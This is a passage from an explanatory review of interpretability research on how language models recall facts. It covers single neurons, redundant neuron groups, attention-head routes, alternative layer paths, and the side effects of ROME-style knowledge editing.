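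Finally, the neurons that write the sport were expected to be the ones that combine the two names, but earlier neurons had already done much of the combining. The excess test for AND gates measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to each part would predict. A median of about 23% of this excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear function, and the rest was already in its input.

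Part of the lookup therefore happens in series, which affects how to count redundant neurons. If a neuron in layer 5 depends on the output of a neuron in layer 2, neither can serve as a backup for the other. Removing the layer 2 neuron also weakens the layer 5 neuron, so adding up their separate effects counts the same contribution twice.

### The baseball neuron

The computation was mostly spread across many neurons, but the researchers found one that clearly mattered for baseball, neuron 6045 in layer 5. A randomly chosen baseball player activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time (this percentage is the AUC). The neuron promotes "baseball" and suppresses "football" through the attention head that extracts the sport.

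Setting this neuron to zero raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.559, while setting it to its average raised the loss to only 0.284. A loss of 0.559 roughly corresponds to a 57% probability for the right answer. Much of the effect of zeroing therefore comes from removing the neuron's usual activation, which is also present for other athletes.

The neuron partly amplifies an answer that earlier layers have already started to form. Its read and write vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it responds to roughly the direction that it writes. To test whether the neuron did anything else, Google DeepMind removed three directions from its read vector: the one the neuron writes and two others that promote baseball. The neuron still distinguished baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 83%, so it must also use other information about the name.

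In news articles, the neuron fired in baseball contexts and sometimes on other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links". The researchers didn't investigate this in detail.

The model's support for "baseball" is only partly concentrated in the baseball neuron. Holding the neuron at its average activation makes a measurable difference, but the model still gives the right answer a high average probability, so other parts of the model must support "baseball" too. Finding out which of them are redundant with the neuron would require removing them along with it.

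### What the athlete study left unexplained

The researchers say that they "mostly failed" at their ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the five layers. After rejecting purely parallel lookup, they considered hashing. In the strict version of this hypothesis, the early layers mix names without using any knowledge of athletes, and only later layers look up the sport. This version did not fit the evidence either. A probe could read some information about the sport in the early layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown pairings of first and last names.

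A looser version, where early layers mostly mix and later ones mostly look up, fits the evidence but is hard to test. In one experiment, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron could still pick out baseball players from what was left, with an AUC of about 60%. This at first suggested that the neuron used information specific to each player, but the researchers later realised that some shared information about baseball can survive the removal if the vectors are noisy, so the result fits either account.

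The researchers' best guess is that there may not be much more structure to find. No general rule connects "Tim Duncan" with basketball, so a network has to memorise the pairing, and there is no particular reason for it to be stored in a form that people can interpret. They also point out that 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons. The study is good evidence that factual recall is spread across neurons and that layers depend on one another. It gives little direct evidence about redundancy, because its neuron experiments removed only one neuron at a time.

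### Relation-specific neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to a kind of fact, such as which country a landmark is in. They studied 12 kinds of fact in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For each kind, they ranked neurons by how well their output distinguished prompts about that kind of fact from other prompts, then set the top 3,000 to zero and asked the model about 50 new subjects.

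Their definition of a neuron is broader than the one used here. It counts the gate and the linear reading of a gated neuron separately, and includes the coordinates of each MLP layer's output. By this definition, the smaller model has 835,584 neurons, so 3,000 is about 0.36% of them.

Zeroing the selected neurons noticeably lowered accuracy for most kinds of fact, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The subjects were new, so the selected neurons must contribute to the kind of fact and not just to particular landmarks or people. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers. Accuracy on landmarks' countries fell to zero in the larger model, but in every other case the model still got some answers right.

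The number of neurons needed varied widely between kinds of fact. Zeroing 50 neurons cut the smaller model's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%. Zeroing 50,000 still left about 20% accuracy on people's occupations. Liu and colleagues suspect that fewer neurons are critical when a kind of fact has fewer possible answers.

They also ran an experiment that bears on redundancy. They took the questions that the smaller model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but wrongly without the top 3,000. Then they zeroed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000. If the loss of those 2,000 neurons had been solely responsible for the wrong answers, the model should have failed again.

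Across the 12 kinds of fact, there were 103 such questions, and the model failed again on only 25. On the other 78, it still answered correctly after losing either group of neurons, but not after losing both. This was true of all six questions about landmarks' countries. The main exception was questions about athletes' positions, where losing the 2,000 neurons alone caused 11 of the 20 failures.

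Liu and colleagues call this a cumulative effect. It is also redundancy between two large groups, like that between A and C in the landmark example. Neither group has to be a complete copy of the knowledge or respond when the other disappears. Each may supply part of a margin large enough to survive the loss of one group. Since the researchers measured accuracy, their results don't show how much each group contributed to the margin.

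Facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons also tended to be more common in a large public collection of text, used as a stand-in for Llama 2's training data, which isn't public. The difference was statistically significant in the larger model (*p* = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (*p* = 0.11). This pattern would be expected if training keeps rewarding wider margins, because a model has more opportunities to widen the margin of a common fact.

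### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report that factual recall is much more concentrated. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or other named thing. "Grandmothers" in the title refers to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

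For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as *z*, the number of standard deviations above its average on unrelated prompts, and scored the neuron as

score = (average of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

A neuron with an average *z* of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The score therefore favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell.

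In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these cells were in the first six of 28 layers. The cell for Paris was neuron 231 in layer 1, and the same neuron ranked first when the name was written in other scripts. Some entities share a cell, as Madrid does with the football club Atlético de Madrid and Troy does with Helen of Troy.

The researchers tested whether recall depends on a cell by multiplying the cell's activation by a negative number. They scored recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal recall and 0 is its recall for an unknown name. When they multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 cells had a specific effect like this.

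Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but, as in the Dallas experiment, reversing and amplifying a neuron's output is a much larger change than removing it. The reversed output could overwhelm other neurons that would have compensated if the neuron had only been removed. Setting the neuron to its average activation would better test whether the model needs it.

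The second experiment tested whether activating one cell is enough for the model to answer a question about an entity. The researchers took questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", gave "X" an average entity's vector, and activated one cell there. They counted a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's top five. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, activating the right cell worked 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for activating either another entity's cell or none.

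Activating five neurons instead of one increased the number of successes only from 41 to 42 of 79 entities. But the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, trying values up to 200 times the normal difference from the average. They acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic.

This shows that one neuron can often trigger recall, but it doesn't rule out redundancy. Several neurons could each be enough on their own, like the inputs to an OR gate, so that no particular one is necessary. The search also ranks neurons one at a time, so it could miss entities that the model recognises from a combination of weaker neurons.

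Entity cells may also be much less important in other models. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but other model families gave weaker results:

| Model | Cells with a specific effect when reversed (of 200) | Of these, enough to trigger recall |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
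| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The test for triggering recall here used up to five neurons per entity, so even the last column doesn't count only single-neuron successes.

### High-scoring neurons that suppress the answer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and got the opposite result. On 20 factual prompts, zeroing the 20 highest-ranked neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The probability rose on 17 prompts, barely changed on two and fell by 2.1 points on one.

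Eight neurons were also each in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to a set of 27 neurons that Balogh had identified from their behaviour on ordinary text, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Some of these push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them can make a factual answer more likely.

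Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust a prediction that earlier parts of the model have already made, and that a high score measures a neuron's influence, not whether it stores the fact. Zeroing 20 of the 27 made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so they do have a use.

It is unclear why removing 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer. By the original definition, a positive score means that removing that neuron alone lowers this probability, so removing 20 such neurons could raise it only if they interact strongly. The ranking may instead have included neurons with negative scores, which would fit Balogh's view that the ranking measures influence in general. Reporting the sign of each score and the effect of each single removal would show which explanation is correct.

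Balogh also tested what the layer's other neurons, about 3,040 of them, promote by themselves. The right answer reached the top ten on only 18 of 160 prompts, mostly strongly constrained phrases such as "300,000 km per second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. The last MLP layer therefore seems to contribute little to recalling a capital, at least in this small model.

### Where the findings conflict

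Most of the studies examined different stages of recall, so their results can't be compared directly:

| Study | Model | Where the neurons are | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base | mostly top layers, at the blank | A few neurons with a moderate joint effect |
| Chen and colleagues (second study) | GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B | connected neurons in different layers | Redundancy, possibly from contributions that add |
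| Google DeepMind | Pythia-2.8B | layers 2 to 6, last token of the name | Spread, partly in series, with one stronger neuron |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 | mostly middle layers | Spread, with redundancy between large groups |
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | layers 0 to 5, last token of the name | Concentration for many popular entities |
| Balogh | GPT-2 Small | last layer | High-ranked neurons that together suppress the answer |

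To say where the Eiffel Tower is, a model has to recognise the name, retrieve facts about the tower, identify that the prompt asks for a city, and produce the word. The model can rely on a single neuron at one of these stages and have redundant neurons at another. Suppose an early neuron recognises "Eiffel Tower", and A, C and D all depend on its output. Removing that neuron turns off all three, so the margin falls from 1.5 to −1.5 and the model answers "London". If the early neuron is intact, the model still answers "Paris" after losing any one of A, C and D. Whether a study reports concentration or redundancy can therefore depend on which stage it examines.

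Balogh suggests that middle layers promote the right answer while it is still weak, and that the last layer mainly corrects a nearly complete prediction. This would reconcile the GPT-2 result with earlier evidence that MLP layers help to recall facts. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts, and this explanation doesn't show that Dai and colleagues were wrong about BERT, where facts of different kinds shared almost no knowledge neurons.

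The entity cells and the Michael Jordan experiment are harder to reconcile, because both concern early layers and the last token of a name. An entity cell should affect many facts about the same person. If Pythia had such a neuron for Jordan in layers 2 to 6, and averaging it had damaged all nine facts, the neuron's effects on those facts would have been correlated. They mostly weren't. There are at least three possible reasons:

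- The neuron might be in layer 0 or 1, which the experiment didn't cover. Qwen's cells for Trump and Paris are both in layer 1.
- Other neurons might cover for it when a researcher sets it to its average, but not when a researcher multiplies it by −3.
- Pythia might not rely on such neurons at all, which would fit the weak results outside the Qwen family.

Running both interventions on the same people in both models, with layers 0 and 1 included, would help distinguish these explanations. If the second explanation is right, averaging the Obama cell in Qwen should do little damage even though reversing it does a lot.

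The amount of redundancy can also vary between groups of neurons in one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the strongest single neuron of the six for words beginning with a vowel is redundant. But Shilov and colleagues also found a group that copies text from earlier in the prompt, and one neuron in it was critical. Removing that neuron raised the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities shift, from 0.05 to 7.37. Neither group recalls facts, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that every fact in a model is equally redundant.

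The factual studies removed single neurons, pairs, clusters or long ranked lists, but none of these tests finds the smallest group of neurons whose removal changes an answer. Yavuz looked for that group by testing every subset of 12 neurons. Without such tests, researchers sometimes infer redundancy from disagreement between methods. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares a causal ranking with a correlational one in five models. The two rankings agree on the most important neuron in only one model. In three others, they agree on the attention head but not on the dimension inside it. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which may be right, but the methods could also disagree because they measure different things. Removing both dimensions together, and then each alone, would test for redundancy more directly.

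## Several routes through attention heads and layers

Like neurons, several attention heads can make the same answer more likely, and a model may be able to look up a fact with more than one set of layers. Editing one layer to change a fact might therefore leave other layers able to supply the old answer.

### Two sets of candidates

Chughtai and colleagues studied how attention heads and MLP layers combine when Pythia-2.8B recalls a fact. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten kinds of fact, such as a landmark's country, an athlete's sport and a country's capital. They kept only prompts where the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and it was usually the highest.

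On the prompt "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "France" had the highest logit, followed by "Belgium" and then "Paris". As in the Colosseum example, the model seems to raise the logits of two sets of words that both include "France": words connected with the subject, such as "Paris", and words of the requested kind, such as "Belgium".

To find out which parts raise each set, the researchers split each head's direct contribution to the logits by the tokens it came from. For each kind of fact, they compared how much a head contributed to the right answer, on average, from the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and from the relation ("is in the country of"). The ratio determines the type of head:

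- A subject head gets more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. It raises facts about the subject, often regardless of what the prompt asks. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raises "basketball".
- A relation head gets more than ten times as much from the relation. It raises many words of the right kind, such as countries, and hardly responds to which landmark the prompt names.
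- A mixed head falls between these limits and does both jobs.

The researchers acknowledge that the limit of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A mixed head in layer 23 shows how the two sets overlap on the Eiffel Tower prompt. These are its largest contributions to the logits:

| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.18 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| French | 1.23 | 0.31 | 1.53 |
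| Paris | 1.08 | 0.35 | 1.43 |

From the subject alone, this head would favour "French". The relation adds slightly more to "France", which puts it first.

The two sources aren't always independent, because information about the subject can reach the relation's tokens before a later head reads them. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head attended only to the relation but still raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the athlete's name, the head raised the same sports for every athlete. So two heads that look like separate routes may both depend on the same earlier lookup.

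### What the MLP layers add at the final token

The fourth source is the MLP layers at the final token. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined output most strongly boosted countries such as Niger, Georgia, Zimbabwe and Haiti, and "France" was not among the top 50 words. The MLP layers raise "France" only as one country among many.

They still supplied the largest share of the right answer's logit. Across all the prompts, 30% came from MLP layers, 27% from mixed heads, 24% from relation heads and 18% from subject heads. (These figures leave out several components that lower the right answer's logit, and they measure each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary.)

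Whether all four sources count as routes to "France" depends on which alternative it is compared with. A component that raises the scores of all countries by the same amount helps "France" score higher than a word such as "the", but doesn't increase its margin over "Belgium".

Chughtai and colleagues call this way of recalling facts additive, but their definition is stricter than a simple sum. Several components must independently raise the right answer, and their effects must overlap on that answer but differ on other words. Requiring different effects on other words excludes identical duplicates, which only make the model more confident. Two identical subject heads could therefore be perfectly redundant and still not meet the definition. The two divisibility tests in the divisible-by-6 example meet it but aren't redundant.

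The researchers also measured how much each source matters by removing its direct contribution to the logits. They left the rest of the model as it was, to avoid triggering the Hydra effect. For the prompts about countries, this gave:

| Direct contribution removed | Loss | Approximate probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 60% |
| MLP layers | 1.57 | 21% |
| Subject heads | 1.79 | 17% |
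| Mixed heads | 2.42 | 9% |
| Relation heads | 4.13 | 2% |

The relation heads matter most here, although they contain little information about the landmark. Without them, words that aren't countries become much more competitive. Removing any of the four sources greatly increases the loss, so none is redundant by this measure, but the loss doesn't show how often the top answer changed. The results vary between kinds of fact. For athletes' sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, perhaps because the mixed heads also attend to the athlete's name.

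### Alternative paths through the layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for alternative routes at an earlier stage, where the model turns a name into a representation from which it can read a fact. They asked which layers have to process the name before the model can answer. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to facts.

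One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The first operation, called lock, finds where the work on the name can stop:

1. Choose a layer and save what it outputs at the tokens of "Angela Merkel".
2. Copy that output into every later layer at the same tokens, so that no later layer processes the name any further.
3. Repeat for other layers, and find the earliest one for which the model still answers "German".

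In this example, the earliest such layer is layer 9. The second operation, called isolate, tests whether the model needs every layer up to that point. It uses activations from a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", to which the answer is "English". For a proposed path of layers:

1. Give the first layer in the path the original embedding of "Angela Merkel".
2. Give each later layer in the path the output of the previous layer in the path.
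3. Give every skipped layer the activations for "Bill Gates".

If the model still answers "German", the layers in the path are enough to produce that answer, even though the skipped layers supply information about the wrong person. The researchers build the path greedily, at each step making the longest jump that preserves the answer. For Merkel, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserved "German". From layer 4, the path could jump to layer 8.

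This gives the primary path, which has to end no later than the layer found by locking. To look for an alternative path, the researchers removed that limit and reran the search, so it could jump to much deeper layers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of primary paths | 5.91 | 7.97 |
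| Average length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of primary paths | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer of alternative paths | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The path lengths include the embedding. A hybrid path joins the early part of a primary path to the later part of an alternative one. Hybrids worked for about a third of prompts, so some layers can take over from others partway through the lookup.

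The alternative paths were longer and deeper than the primary paths, and they skipped many more layers. About two thirds of the primary paths in Llama skipped no layers, so they were less scattered than the paper's title suggests.

### Whether the model uses these paths

These experiments show that different sets of layers can produce the right answer, but they don't show that a model normally has two working routes. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether an undisturbed model uses the deeper layers in this way or whether the alternative paths are leftovers from training.

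The main reason for doubt is that the experiment gives layers unusual inputs. In a normal run, layer 10 receives a name that all the earlier layers have processed. On an alternative path, it might receive the raw embedding. The result shows what layer 10 can do with that input, but it would never receive that input without the researchers' intervention.

The depth of the alternative paths also depends on what the skipped layers receive. When the researchers gave these layers activations from the path itself instead of those for "Bill Gates", the paths stayed about as long, but the alternative ones ended at layer 17.73 on average in Llama, up from 13.93. The researchers suggest that the information about Gates forces the model to compute the answer earlier so that it can override the conflict.

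An alternative path only has to differ from the primary one, so the two can share layers, just as two flipping subsets can share a neuron. The test checks only whether the model's top answer is right, and the margin may be much smaller on the alternative path.

A greedy search can miss paths, and the researchers ran it with only two limits on where a path could end, so they regard their count of alternatives as a lower bound. One could test whether the model can use an alternative without help by disabling the primary path's layers at the name's tokens and letting everything else run normally. If the model still answered correctly, it would have a working backup and not just layers that could form one.

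### Locating a fact and editing it

If a model has several routes to a fact, changing one might not change its answer. But some methods can change the answer by editing one layer. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to choose the layer. They added random noise to the subject's embedding so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations at some layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. On a prompt about the city of the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Restoring the early MLP layers at the end of the subject's name tends to bring much of the probability back, so they concluded that these layers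 retrieve the fact.

ROME then changes the write vectors in one MLP layer. The change has rank one, which means that it adds multiples of a single vector *d* to the neurons' write vectors. If neuron *j* has an activation of *a*ⱼ and its write vector changes by *c*ⱼ × *d*, the layer's output changes by

(*c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂ + …) × *d*

ROME sets the numbers *c* so that the sum is large when the layer processes the subject's name and as small as possible on other text. It sets *d* so that the model gives the new answer.

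An edit like this can outweigh the old fact without removing it. In the landmark example, suppose an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to London by adding 4 to the score for "London". The margin falls from 1.5 to −2.5 and the model answers "London", although neurons A, C and D still contribute 3.0 towards "Paris".

### Why tracing doesn't predict where edits work

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether ROME works best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already got right. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

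The tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation, and tracing still raised this by only 0.2 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful when the aim was to erase a fact instead of replacing it. It helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt like the ones used in tracing, but even then it added at most 3.2 points.

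Hase and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that many layers could store a fact even if only some of them do, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. The hypothesis doesn't require redundant routes before the edit, because the edit can add a new, stronger route.

They also tested a simpler explanation, that facts are spread over so many layers that nearly any edit reaches part of the fact. If so, tracing should predict edit success better for facts that it locates in only a few layers. For the 74 such facts they found, the result was nearly the same. The choice of layer explained 92.7% of the variation in edit success, and tracing raised this to 92.9%. The spread of facts across layers is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch.

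Hochman and colleagues have another explanation. If a name has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, whether or not the model stores the fact there. This explanation requires a lookup with several steps but not redundancy, so it would apply even to a model with only one path. They didn't edit any facts to test it.

The simplest explanation for the mismatch is Hase and colleagues' own, that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where activations carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing finds where a change to the weights can produce a different one. Redundancy could also contribute, since tracing might find one route while an edit works through another, but their results don't show this.

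### Loud facts

Outweighing a fact can have side effects. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) give an example where ROME edits GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt mentions the Louvre and continues with "Obama was born in", the edited model completes it with "Rome". They call this problem "loud facts".

To measure it, they used prompts about subjects similar to the edited one and counted how often the model preferred the right answer to the edit's new answer. They then repeated the test with the edited fact stated at the start of each prompt. For example, after an edit to the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, a prompt might state that it is English and then ask for Montesquieu's native language. These are the results for GPT-J:

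| Version of GPT-J | Right answer preferred, ordinary prompts | Right answer preferred, edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned at one layer | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

MEMIT is a later version of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. The unedited model also did worse when a prompt began with a false statement, so the edits caused only part of the drop in performance. But the drop was much larger with ROME and MEMIT than with fine-tuning.

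The signal could be loud because an edit has to overpower several routes to the old answer. But ROME searches for a vector that makes the new answer very probable, so it could produce a loud fact even if the model had only one route. Comparing how strong an edit needs to be for facts with many routes and for facts with few would help distinguish these explanations.

In *But is it really in Rome?*, Thibodeau (2022) criticises ROME for a different reason. After a ROME edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, GPT-2 wrote as if the tower were there only when the prompt named the tower. When prompted about Rome's famous sights, it wrote about the Colosseum, and it still placed the tower in Paris when prompted about that city.

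These failures aren't good evidence of redundancy. The edit changed only the lookup from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", and going from "Paris" to "Eiffel Tower" is a different lookup. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar point about why models that learn "A is B" often can't answer with A when given B. The heads they studied read facts from a subject's tokens and work in only one direction.

Another of Thibodeau's examples is closer to a second route. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, the model output "English" when the prompt named the actress, but still output "French" when the prompt identified her through a film role. Both prompts require the same fact, but with the second, the model retrieves it without the tokens that trigger the edit.

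### Whether the old fact survives

More recent studies try to make edited models give their old answers again. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited facts such as who is president of the United States, then put text related to the old answer before the question (for example, "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"). Llama 3 8B models edited with ROME returned to the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the type of prefix.

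The researchers kept only cases where at least one of three editing methods had already failed this test, so these rates don't show how often edits fail in general. The prefixes also named or described the old answer, so the model might have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to certain attention heads in later layers. Setting these heads to zero lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, while the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore help restore the old answer, but this doesn't show where that answer comes from. A useful control would be a prefix that names someone who was never president. If the same heads also raised the probability of that name, they would probably be copying it from the prefix.

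Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. They used 3,000 edits to find weights in the edited layer that many edits have in common, and set those weights to zero. They then applied the same selection of weights, which they call a mask, to edits of 1,700 other facts.

With ROME in GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the layer's weights. Before masking, the edited model ranked the old answer above the new one for only 0.2% of facts. After masking, it did so for 82% of the unseen facts, and its top prediction matched the original model's for 77%. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the mask reversed 68% to 82% of unseen edits.

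This is good evidence that the edits mostly hide old facts instead of erasing them, since a mask made from other facts is unlikely to contain the missing answers. The edits also produced unusually large contributions to the new answer. At the edited layer in GPT-2 XL, the contribution was 4.55, compared with 0.13 for the old answer in the original model. Later attention layers added far more to the new answer than they normally add to a true one, and the mask removed most of this excess.

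Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits work by drawing too much attention to the new signal, which suppresses the model's redundant pathways to the old fact. They call this mechanism necessary. When they applied the mask while making new edits with ROME, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so blocking these weights prevented most edits but not all.

The experiment doesn't establish that the old answer survived through a separate route. ROME adds a new signal to a layer but leaves its original weights mostly intact. Removing that signal may let the same layer supply the old answer again, just as removing the 4 on London's side would restore the original margin in the landmark example. To distinguish these cases, researchers could replace the edited layer's whole output at the subject's name with its average over many subjects. If the old answer returned, the other layers would be enough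 to supply it; otherwise, the edited layer's original weights would probably be necessary.
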